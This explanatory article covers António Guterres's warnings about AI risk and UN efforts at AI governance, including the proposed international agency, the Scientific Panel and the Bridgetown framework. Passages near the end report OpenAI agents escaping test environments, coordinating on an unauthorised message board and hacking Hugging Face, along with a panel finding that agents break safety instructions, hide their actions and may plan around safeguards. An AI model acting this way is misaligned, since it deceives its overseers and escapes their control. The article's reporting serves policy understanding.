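# António Guterres on AI risk and global AI governance at the United Nations

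## Guterres, his office and what he says AI threatens

António Guterres is a Portuguese politician and the ninth Secretary-General of the United Nations, the head of its staff. He trained as an engineer, served as prime minister of Portugal from 1995 to 2002 and ran the UN refugee agency from 2005 to 2015. He became Secretary-General in January 2017, and his second five-year term ends on 31 December 2026. In office, he has become one of the most prominent public officials to warn that artificial intelligence could do catastrophic harm, and he has argued throughout his tenure that the UN is the place to govern it. He has pressed for an international AI agency, a scientific panel on AI with a yearly dialogue between governments, and a treaty against weapons that kill without a human decision.

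It is not yet known who will succeed Guterres and inherit these causes. The General Assembly, in which all 193 Member States have a vote, appoints the Secretary-General, but only on the recommendation of the 15-member Security Council. The Council's five permanent members, the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France, each hold a veto. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported on 4 December that the Council's tenth secret straw poll had again produced no winner. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, the UN's trade chief, led with eleven votes in favour and four against, including two from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had fewer supporters but only one permanent member against her. Massoud (2026) notes in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?* that the UN Charter,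 the organisation's founding treaty, has no rule for such a deadlock, and some diplomats expect a senior UN official to act as caretaker.

### What a Secretary-General can do

The Charter makes the Secretary-General the UN's "chief administrative officer". The post comes with a staff, a public platform and the right to bring threats to peace before the Security Council, but no power to make law. Only Member States can create a UN agency or conclude a treaty, and only the Security Council can make decisions on peace and security that bind all of them.

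In *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, the UN's transcript of a press briefing on 12 June 2023, Guterres says he would favour an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. When a reporter asks him to expand on the idea, he answers that only Member States can create such an agency, "not the Secretariat of the United Nations". He says the same of a ban on autonomous weapons.

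At the briefing, he also announced steps he could take without anyone's vote. He said he would appoint a scientific advisory board within days and create a high-level advisory body on AI after the September meetings. He would also issue a code of conduct for online information without asking the General Assembly to approve it, which meant that no government or company would have to follow it. The code appeared in June 2024 as the Global Principles for Information Integrity.

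Even his power to convene had limits. Edith Lederer of the Associated Press reminded him that Secretaries-General had always called it the UN's greatest power, and asked why he did not use the September gathering of world leaders to open a discussion on AI. Guterres replied that a Member State had already announced an AI summit for that year and that the UN would not compete with it. (The state was the United Kingdom.)

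An official in this position works mostly by persuasion, so it matters exactly what he says the danger is, and on whose word.

### From labour markets to "existential threats"

In his first General Assembly speech as Secretary-General, in September 2017, Guterres described AI as a force for development that might also disrupt labour markets, global security and the fabric of societies. By his own later count, only two other leaders used the term at that session. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he recalled having predicted a dramatic impact on "sustainable development, the world of work, and the social fabric". *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate* (Moyo, 2026) reports that he reminded the Assembly of the warning again nine years after he gave it.

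The two documents that followed were administrative in tone, and neither presents AI as a threat to human survival. His Strategy on New Technologies of September 2018 was an internal paper for the UN's own agencies. It dealt with how the UN could use AI, biotechnology, robotics and other new technologies to speed up the Sustainable Development Goals, its 2030 targets on matters such as poverty, health and education, while holding to the Charter and to human rights. One of its principles was to be humble and keep learning. The Roadmap for Digital Cooperation of June 2020 dealt largely with internet access, digital inclusion and rights online, and AI was one of its eight areas for action. Its complaints about AI were that most countries had no part in the discussions about rules, the many initiatives were not connected, and governments lacked people who understood the technology. It promised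 an advisory body on AI, which Guterres did not convene until October 2023.

Guterres's tone changed because of generative AI, which produces text and images on request, and especially because of ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. In July 2023 he told the Security Council that the new systems had "shocked and impressed" him. By then he had already made the remark on AI that newspapers quote most often.

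On 12 June 2023, at the launch of a policy brief on disinformation, Guterres said that the alarm over generative AI was loudest among the developers who had designed it, according to his prepared text, *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity* (2023). He said these scientists and experts had declared the technology an existential threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war", and added his own view that "We must take those warnings seriously."

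He did not say which warning he meant. Lederer, in the same room, mentioned a letter signed by 350 leading scientists and AI makers, which fits the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, had published two weeks earlier. The statement called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it did not claim that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war. If this was his source, his paraphrase was already stronger than the original, and some newspapers went further. Oman Observer's *AI threat similar to nuclear war risk* attributes the comparison to the "UN chief" in its headline and first sentence, and mentions only afterwards that he was citing experts.

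Later in the briefing, James Bays of Al Jazeera asked Guterres for his own assessment. Guterres saw immense opportunities in health, the environment and education. He said the serious problem was the possible removal of human agency, "and that for me is the central question". He feared a development that would create "a monster that nobody will be able to control". His answer was a strong warning about control, but it included no estimate of extinction risk and no nuclear comparison.

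Guterres again separated others' warnings from his own on 18 July 2023, at the Security Council's first debate on AI. He said that AI's creators "themselves have warned" of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". Speaking for himself, he said that terrorists, criminals or states could use AI to cause "horrific levels of death and destruction", and that AI was one of the long-term global risks from which the Charter obliges the UN to protect later generations.

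After that, Guterres gradually stopped attributing warnings of existential risk to AI developers and began making them himself. In his General Assembly speech of September 2023, he said that generative AI might lead humanity across a Rubicon and into more danger than it could control. In January 2024, he told business and political leaders at the World Economic Forum in Davos that climate chaos and the runaway development of AI without guardrails were serious, even existential threats, and that every new version of generative AI raised the risk of grave unintended consequences. In September 2024, he told the Assembly that new technologies posed an unpredictable existential risk.

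A year later he again dropped the description of AI as existential. Guterres (2025), in *Secretary-General's address to the Opening of the General Debate*, spoke of tools for mass surveillance, mass social control, mass disruption "and even mass destruction", but said the world should ask "not how to stop it, but how to steer it" towards the common good.

He used the word again in 2026, and this time he also spoke about speed. At a press conference on 16 September, he gave nearly half his remarks to AI and named "three existential threats", which Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026) lists as runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. Six days later, in his last address to the General Assembly, he asked leaders to prepare for "the responsible pacing of AI" (Slodkowski, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*,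 2026). Pacing AI is quite different from steering it, but he was not calling for any one country or company to stop, because he had told reporters the week before that voluntary pauses would fail if only a few countries took part. In the same address, he urged AI rivals to manage "shared existential risks" together, as the Cold War rivals had done, according to ABC News' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026).

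Guterres seems to use "existential" for anything that could break the order on which societies depend. Researchers who write about existential risk usually use the word more narrowly, to mean human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Guterres put inequality on the same list as runaway AI, although even deep inequality is not an obvious candidate for either outcome. On this reading, his position did change between 2023 and 2026, but by less than it appears. He came to present AI, on his own authority, as one of the gravest dangers of the age, but he never offered a probability of extinction or his own argument for one.

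### The harms he names most often

Guterres gave his fullest recent account of his concerns about AI in a speech to the Security Council on 24 November 2026, at a debate on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he named three risks for peace and security: AI on the battlefield, AI-driven falsehoods, and an uncontrolled race between companies and between powers.

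Guterres said that wars had become testing grounds for AI-enabled targeting, within reach of armed groups as well as states, and that connecting AI to the command of nuclear weapons would be "a recipe for catastrophe". He asserted the danger himself, but relied on reports for the claim that algorithms already shape life-and-death decisions. His most consistent demand follows from this danger, and Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) quotes him telling Security Council ambassadors: "killer robots must have no place in our future."

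Disinformation is the theme on which his views are most settled, and he speaks about it without relying on experts. In June 2023 he said that online hate and lies were feeding conflict and threatening democracy, public health and climate action, and had made the work of UN peacekeepers and aid workers more dangerous. By November 2026 he was saying that AI had "turbocharged" the problem and that parties cannot agree on peace if they cannot agree on what is real.

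At the 2023 briefing, Guterres cited a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study as showing that false information multiplies six times more than true information on one platform. This differs slightly from the study's finding, published in 2018, that true stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people on Twitter. The study predates generative AI and attributed the difference to what people chose to share. It supports his case against the business model of social media, which he says rewards engagement over truth, but offers little support for his claim about AI.

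Deciding what counts as false is also politically difficult. When a Russian journalist asked Guterres in 2023 who would decide, he divided the responsibility among platforms, civil society, users, governments and advertisers. An unnamed diplomat quoted in the Oman Observer article said, "One country's disinformation is another's truth".

Guterres has since described the loss of human control, his "central question" of 2023, in more concrete terms. In September 2026 he told the Assembly that people were "increasingly handing over power to machines". His examples were autonomous weapons and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) "going rogue" (Louis, 2026, *UN chief warns of humans handing power to machines*). This concern includes two different worries. One is that a system acts against the wishes of the people who run it. The other is that people give up decisions they ought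 to keep, which can happen even when the system works as its makers intended. Guterres seldom separates them, although better engineering might fix the first and would not fix the second.

Guterres also worries about who owns AI. In 2025 he said it was "concentrated in a few hands". In 2026 he described an "extraordinary transfer of power" from governments to a handful of corporations and individuals. Moyo reports that he also argued that year that data, computing capacity and algorithms were coming to determine the balance of power, as territory, industry and finance once had. He told the Security Council in November that most states had had little say in the technology, and that AI companies should answer for their products as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants do. He makes all these claims in his own voice, and sceptics about extinction probably find them the easiest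 part of his account to accept.

Guterres later added energy and water to his concerns about AI. In his 2025 Assembly speech, he mentioned tools that "drain energy, strain ecosystems" and intensify competition for critical minerals. L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance, warns against letting technology 'vibe-code' future* (2026) reports that in Geneva on 6 July 2026 he called on major AI companies to run all their data centers on renewable energy by 2030 and disclose the full environmental footprint of their systems. In November he added that data centers' energy and water use and the rush for minerals were already inflaming tensions within communities and between countries. Renewable power would solve only part of the problem, since a solar-powered data center may still need a lot of water for cooling, and its builders would still need the minerals.

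Guterres has attributed other claims to named sources. In July 2023 he cited the UN's human rights chief for the concern that AI can amplify bias, reinforce discrimination and enable new levels of surveillance by authoritarian governments, and the finance industry for the estimate that AI could add 10 to 15 trillion dollars to the world economy by 2030. He later began to warn about surveillance in his own voice, as he did with existential risk.

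### Extinction and the harm already done

Many researchers object when talk of AI's threats extends to human extinction. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, made this objection in March 2023 in response to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. They argued that focusing on hypothetical future machines draws attention away from harms that companies are causing now, such as the exploitation of workers, the spread of AI-generated falsehoods and the concentration of power in few hands. They also argued that talk of powerful digital minds makes the technology seem responsible for these harms, when people and companies decided to build and sell it.

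Guterres accepts much of this argument. When he passed on the nuclear comparison, he also said that the arrival of generative AI "must not distract us" from the harm that digital technology was already causing. He repeated the point when Bays pressed him, and mentioned people killed, rights violated and privacy destroyed. In September 2023 he told the General Assembly that many of the dangers of digital technology were already here. The coverage of the June briefing supported the critics' point, since he had come to talk about disinformation but the headline was about nuclear war.

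Guterres asks for institutions that can deal with both kinds of threat. He told the Security Council in July 2023 that the best approach would address existing problems "while also creating the capacity to monitor and respond to future risks". By 2026 he was also arguing that the danger lies in "technology without accountability", a principle that applies to a platform that profits from lies as well as to a laboratory that loses control of a model. This also answers the complaint about misplaced responsibility, because it places responsibility on the companies.

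The principle seems sound to me, but setting priorities is difficult. The measures that would restrain disinformation (different business models, data open to researchers, pressure from advertisers) have little in common with those that would catch a dangerous new model before its release, and diplomats have limited time for either. On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres asked Member States to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he called for a shared understanding of emerging risks, independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems, and openness about serious incidents and near misses. These measures mostly address the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. They would do much less about the falsehoods and the data centers'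 water use that he described to the Security Council the next day.

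## The proposal for an international AI agency

Guterres got the idea of an international AI agency from the AI industry. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then three of OpenAI's leaders, published a short essay called *Governance of superintelligence*. They argued that the world would probably eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most powerful AI projects. The agency would cover only projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect them, demand audits, test whether they met safety standards and limit how widely a company released them. Altman and his colleagues wanted it to focus on existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to each country.

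Guterres endorsed the idea three weeks later, at his press briefing of 12 June, and noted that only Member States could act on it. British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had also supported it, according to News24Wire's *UN chief Guterres backs proposal to form watchdog to monitor AI* (2023). Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, told Al Jazeera that regulation was a global issue but that he did not expect one agency to do all of it.

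### Three models with very different powers

In his speech to the Security Council on 18 July, Guterres put the proposal more loosely. He welcomed "calls from some Member States" for a new UN entity and named three models for it: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

The IAEA, founded in 1957, is the only one of the three with inspectors who check that states are not secretly making weapons. ICAO writes the technical rules of international aviation. A government that cannot follow one of its standards must tell ICAO so, and ICAO audits how well governments supervise their airlines. It does not ground aircraft, but other states do so by refusing entry to unsafe airlines. The IPCC's scientists assess published research on climate change, and governments approve the summary of each report line by line. The IPCC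 has no rules to enforce, so governments decide for themselves how to respond.

An AI body modeled on the IPCC would have no power over companies or states, while one modeled on the IAEA would send foreign officials into data centers. Guterres did not choose between them, which was prudent because he had no power to create either. But he said the new body should "establish and administer internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance", which is much more than the IPCC does. He also wanted it to gather experts and lend them to governments, which he said had "a huge skills gap" in AI.

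### What the Security Council made of it

The verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023) shows that none of the Council's fifteen members took up the proposal for a new entity. Several still wanted the UN to act. Ecuador called for a legally binding framework, and Mozambique thought states should negotiate a treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk. Brazil and Ghana wanted the whole UN membership to discuss AI, not only the Security Council.

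Two outside experts briefed the meeting. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that governments could not leave AI development to private companies. He pointed out that there were no agreed standards, or even best practices, for testing the most advanced systems for misuse or safety flaws, and said that any approach that began with "grand policy ideas" and lacked good measurements would fail. Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that the UN must be central in setting up a framework for AI, and he suggested a Security Council working group on AI for peace and security.

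China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, supported a "central coordinating role" for the UN and said many of Guterres's proposals deserved study. He also wanted countries to be free to govern AI in ways that suited their own conditions. The American representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, welcomed more discussion in the Council and promised to work through UN bodies, but the measures he described were American: voluntary guidelines for managing AI risk, a meeting between President Biden and the leading companies, and a proposed declaration on military AI. The United Kingdom, which chaired the debate, listed about ten existing forums and announced its own summit for the autumn.

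Russia was the only one of the four to reject the idea outright. Its representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, doubted that the Council was the right place to discuss AI, expected the scientific discussion of the risks to take years, and said that Russia opposed "supranational oversight bodies for AI". Russia's position has barely changed since. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language report on the Council's September 2026 discussion of AI, describes a Russian diplomat insisting that states should decide on controls at the national level.

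Guterres attended the British summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 and argued that the principles for governing AI should come from the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. They agreed to hold more summits and support shared scientific work, but did not propose an agency.

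### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Guterres had conceded in his July speech that AI would be hard to govern for three reasons. Powerful models were already available to the public. AI tools, unlike nuclear material, could move around the world and leave very little trace. Private companies led the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies. How much these differences weaken the comparison with the IAEA depends on which part of the agency's work is being compared.

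The IAEA is best known for its inspections. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras to check that none of it goes missing. This is feasible because the material is physical and scarce. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount a state would need for a first bomb, so inspectors know how large a loss to look for.

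A trained AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy, so no inspector could account for models the way the IAEA accounts for plutonium. But Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that large-scale computing is the part of AI that outsiders can most easily detect and measure, because it requires very many specialised chips that only a few companies can make.

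A company would struggle to hide a very large training run from a government that was looking for it. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report any training run that used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (President Trump revoked the order in 2025). Nvidia's H100, the leading chip at the time, performs around 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so a run of that size needs about 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or 30,000 chips working for more than three months.

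In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit described how inspectors might detect undeclared training runs. Chips in large data centers would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would check a sample of chips to see whether the record explained the snapshots. If it did not, someone had carried out an undeclared run. An agency could in principle do this without publishing the model or the data.

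This is the best argument for an IAEA-like body because it answers the point about traces. It also explains why companies and governments might want one. A developer that fears its rivals will keep going won't slow down just because they promise to, but it might if inspectors could check that they had slowed down too.

The strongest argument against inspections is that powerful AI will not stay scarce. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that limiting it to a few organizations is very hard to enforce, since the cost of building a model of any given ability keeps falling. They also thought such limits dangerous, because a world that relies on guarding a few models is fragile if one of them gets out. They would rather make society more resilient to misuse. The threshold of 10^26 operations shows why enforcement is hard. If researchers find a method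 that needs a tenth of the computing, a developer could train an equally capable model with 3,000 of the same chips in the same time and stay below the threshold. Inspecting new training runs also cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

Inspection looks feasible for the largest training runs, at least for some years, and much less feasible for everything else. That might be enough if the main fear is that the leading companies will lose control of their newest systems, but it would do little about disinformation or ordinary crime.

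The IAEA also sets safety standards, and this part of its work transfers most easily to AI. Most of its standards are advice that governments may adopt into their own law. An AI body could publish agreed tests in the same way, without inspecting anyone, if someone had first worked out what to test. Clark complained in 2023 that no one had. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Altman was still asking for common ways to measure capabilities and assess risks when he spoke to Security Council members on 23 September 2026.

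Under the nuclear bargain, states that gave up the bomb expected help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology, such as power stations and radiotherapy, and the IAEA provides some of it. For AI, the equivalent would be computing power, training and access to good models. But private companies lead AI development, and a government cannot promise other countries a model that it does not own. Freely available models also weaken the bargain, since a country that can download a capable system has less reason to accept inspectors in return for one.

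Private ownership is a smaller obstacle to inspection itself. The IAEA already inspects company-owned nuclear plants because their host governments have agreed to it.

The analogy is weakest for the last function, reporting violations. The IAEA's board can refer a state to the Security Council, as it did with North Korea and Iran, but the Council's permanent members can veto any penalty. The nuclear system also puts its main duties on states without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which are also the Council's five permanent members, accept inspections only at facilities they have volunteered. An AI agency modelled closely on the IAEA would therefore inspect almost every country except the United States and China, where the most advanced systems are. To be useful, it would have to start with those two, and either could veto Security Council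 action on its findings.

### The Advisory Body declines to recommend an agency

Guterres put the question to his High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts who reported to him in September 2024. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), discusses it in a part headed "An international AI agency?" The experts decided against an agency, at least for now, and did not include one in their seven recommendations. For the UN itself, they proposed only a small AI office in the Secretariat, close to the Secretary-General, to act as the "glue" between the other new arrangements.

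The experts wrote that Member States might later need to consider a stronger institution, with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated. The possible triggers they mentioned were AI systems that people could not control or contain, and systems that no one could trace back to a person, company or state. They also recognized that waiting for such signs might mean responding too late. Scientific assessments and regular dialogue between governments were supposed to give some warning.

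Events in 2026 came closer to the first of these conditions than most of the experts probably expected. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), in July a group of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People regained control and knew whose agents they were, so the condition about untraceable systems was not met. But the Advisory Body had not specified how much loss of control would be enough, and nobody was responsible for deciding whether the conditions had been met.

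Guterres did not revive the proposal for an agency in response. He still compared AI with nuclear energy and aviation, but to argue that companies should be answerable. *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (Global Issues, 2026) quotes an example from his speech opening the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. National courts and regulators can do much of the work of holding companies answerable without an international inspectorate.

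### The Bridgetown framework

By the autumn, Guterres's main request was for a multilateral framework on AI risks. He raised it in his General Assembly address on 22 September 2026 and made it the centrepiece of the summit that he and Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados hosted in Bridgetown on 23 November. He set the one-year deadline and asked for the framework to be "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). In remarks quoted in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he made the more modest call to "begin discussions", which would not give his successor a deadline for agreeing on a text.

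The framework would include independent evaluation, openness about incidents, shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and help for countries that could not do these things alone. EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Guterres wanted countries to use comparable evaluations and the same terms, while leaving room for national approaches to differ. In effect, he dropped the IAEA's inspectors but kept its work on standards and technical help, and added the sharing of incidents.

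Before the summit, Guterres's envoy for digital technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation" (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). He described it as something countries could use to build their own safety institutions. An agency would need a founding treaty, a budget and staff with the right to enter buildings or demand records. The framework Gill described needs none of these, so countries could agree to it far more easily, though they could also ignore it more easily.

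The hard part is "independent and credible oversight", because companies can refuse to let evaluators in unless the law compels them to. Governments can either pass such laws, in which case the framework does lead to regulation, or leave the oversight voluntary. Guterres did not settle this in Bridgetown, and participants did not have to, since the organisers had planned no negotiated outcome.

Two other leaders offered ways to put pressure on companies without an agency. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, said in a video message that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before they could sell in a market. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. His proposal is close to how aviation safety works, where the penalty is losing access to other countries' territory. Mottley agreed that her government should have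 a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, and said that this had to be "a condition of the sale". Barbados is a small market and could not easily impose such a condition alone, but a large group of countries might be able to.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States opposed the whole approach. Hours after Guterres asked the General Assembly for a framework in September, President Trump told the same audience that his country rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". On 19 November, four days before the Bridgetown summit, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form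 of globalist regulation" and would not allow it, Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports.

Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported in June that American officials were talking to allies about joint responses to certain security threats, even though the administration refused to work with international bodies on rules for AI. The Center on International Cooperation notes that by October the United States had also reached a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. Guterres wanted his framework to include sharing information about incidents, and the Americans were evidently willing to do some of this as long as the UN was not in charge.

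China was much friendlier to the UN. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described it in September as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, which fits what Zhang had told the Council in 2023. Such support commits Beijing to little while the proposal is for a voluntary framework that each country can adapt. It is much less clear whether China would let foreign inspectors examine its data centers, and a framework without inspectors does not require China to decide.

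The United States was not alone in its doubts about the UN. On 25 November, two days after the summit, a General Assembly committee voted on a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. It passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, and both the United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The 79 countries in favour were well short of half the UN's membership, and they were voting on where to hold discussions, a far smaller commitment than independent oversight of AI.

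## The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The draft that split the committee on 25 November dealt partly with two bodies that already exist. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence about the technology, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together once a year to discuss the technology. Guterres made much more progress on these than on an agency, though it took him five years.

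Guterres began in September 2021 with *Our Common Agenda*, a report on the UN's future that Member States had requested for its 75th anniversary. The report contained very little about AI. He proposed that governments agree on a Global Digital Compact, a set of shared principles for digital technology, and suggested that it might promote regulation of AI in line with shared global values. He did not yet propose a scientific panel on AI.

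### The Advisory Body and its seven recommendations

The proposal for the panel came from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Guterres convened in October 2023. He chose its 39 members, from 33 countries, out of more than 2,000 nominations, according to the body's *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024). Carme Artigas, then Spain's state secretary for AI, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, co-chaired the body. It published an interim report in December 2023 and *Governing AI for Humanity* in September 2024.

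The best-known finding of the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence is that 118 countries were party to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives from outside the UN, which included the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none in its Western group. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were party to all seven initiatives.

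The count exaggerates the contrast a little. One of the seven initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so only the G7's members, the seven countries at the top, could have joined all seven. The experts also left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two 2024 General Assembly resolutions, which almost every country supported. But the figure of 118 does not depend on the G7 statement alone, and it supports the experts' main claim that most of the world had joined none of the rule-making outside the UN.

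They made seven recommendations, which had fared very differently by late 2026.

| Recommendation | What the experts wanted | Where it stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Independent experts issuing annual reports, quarterly digests and ad hoc warnings | At work since February 2026, with a preliminary report and one brief |
| Policy dialogue | Two meetings a year of governments and others | One meeting a year: Geneva in July 2026, New York in May 2027 |
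| Standards exchange | A register of definitions and standards, and a forum to find gaps | Partly in place: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and other standards bodies opened a shared database in 2025 |
| Capacity network | Linked centres offering training, computing power and data | More than 20 countries had nominated centres by July 2026 |
| Global fund | Money for countries that lack basic AI capacity | Still a proposal in July 2026, with a target of $3 billion |
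| Data framework | Common definitions and principles for data used in AI | No framework of its own; a UN working group is discussing data governance in general |
| AI office | A small office close to the Secretary-General | The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, opened in 2025, which covers all digital technology |

Governments moved fastest on the panel and the dialogue, which cost little and oblige nobody to do anything.

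### From the Compact to resolution 79/325

Member States committed to both the scientific panel and the global dialogue on 22 September 2024, when they adopted the Global Digital Compact at the Summit of the Future in New York. The Advisory Body had published its final report three days earlier, but negotiators had been working with the two ideas since the spring. Russia tried at the last minute to amend the wider agreement that included the Compact. African countries led the opposition, and the Assembly voted by 143 to 7 not to consider the amendment.

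The Compact left open who would sit on the panel and how the dialogue would work. Spain and Costa Rica led another eleven months of talks on these details, and the General Assembly adopted the result as resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, by consensus according to the UN's summary of the meeting. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, said the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" but still expected serious help with building AI capacity. The United States did not call a vote on the AI resolution, though at the same meeting it called one on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against that text.

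### How the Panel works

The Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Guterres picked them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The resolution allows at most two members of any one nationality, and IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists two from the United States. The members chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as their first co-chairs.

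The Panel's members write an annual report and shorter briefs on fast-moving issues. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) describes the annual reports as "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning they can explain what a policy would probably do but cannot tell governments to adopt it. The Panel has no mandate on military AI, which states discuss in separate UN talks. The UN's digital office coordinates the Panel's secretariat, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO. It does not direct the scientific work, and nobody at the UN has to approve the findings.

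Unlike the IPCC's summaries, the Panel's reports do not need governments' approval, so a government with something to lose cannot soften their wording or delay them. But a government that has approved an IPCC summary finds it awkward to dispute the science afterwards, and the Panel's reports do not have that advantage.

The Panel's independence also depends on how its members were appointed. On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list of 40, and the Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Another 72 countries did not vote. According to the UN's summary of the meeting, the United States complained that the Panel and the Dialogue were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Inquirer reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

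Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to Russia's nominee, saying that he helped run a leading state-owned bank. The British delegate urged the Panel's members to agree on rules for using evidence and handling disagreements, and to publish them. That seems wise for a body whose members serve in a personal capacity but may have employers with an interest in the result.

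### Two publications in three months

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the vote. According to the Panel's page for the report, its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth in what AI can do. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to the economy, human rights and child safety. It also says that governments need evidence to make good policy, but may lose the chance to act if they wait until that evidence is conclusive.

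The co-chairs were blunter in their own statements. Bengio said there was growing evidence of deceptive behavior by AI systems and that science could not currently guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Ressa said that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits".

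On 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York, the Panel released its first brief, on the summer's incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. The Panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Researchers had long thought that this required the system to have a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allowed it to do so. According to Bengio, all three conditions were now present in a real system.

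The Panel concluded that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, a problem they know how to fix. Its more worrying conclusion was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Better security would help contain such an agent but would not change its goals. The Panel also questioned whether today's safeguards would still work once agents could understand them and plan around them.

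It did not predict a severe loss of control, nor did it treat the uncertainty as evidence that the systems would stay controllable. That position is careful, but some of the language around it was less so. According to the press release, the traditional model of safeguarding was "unravelling", and Qinghua Lu, a member of the Panel, said that "we need to" adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones. That comes close to the kind of advice the Panel is supposed to avoid.

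### Geneva, New York and the Russian draft
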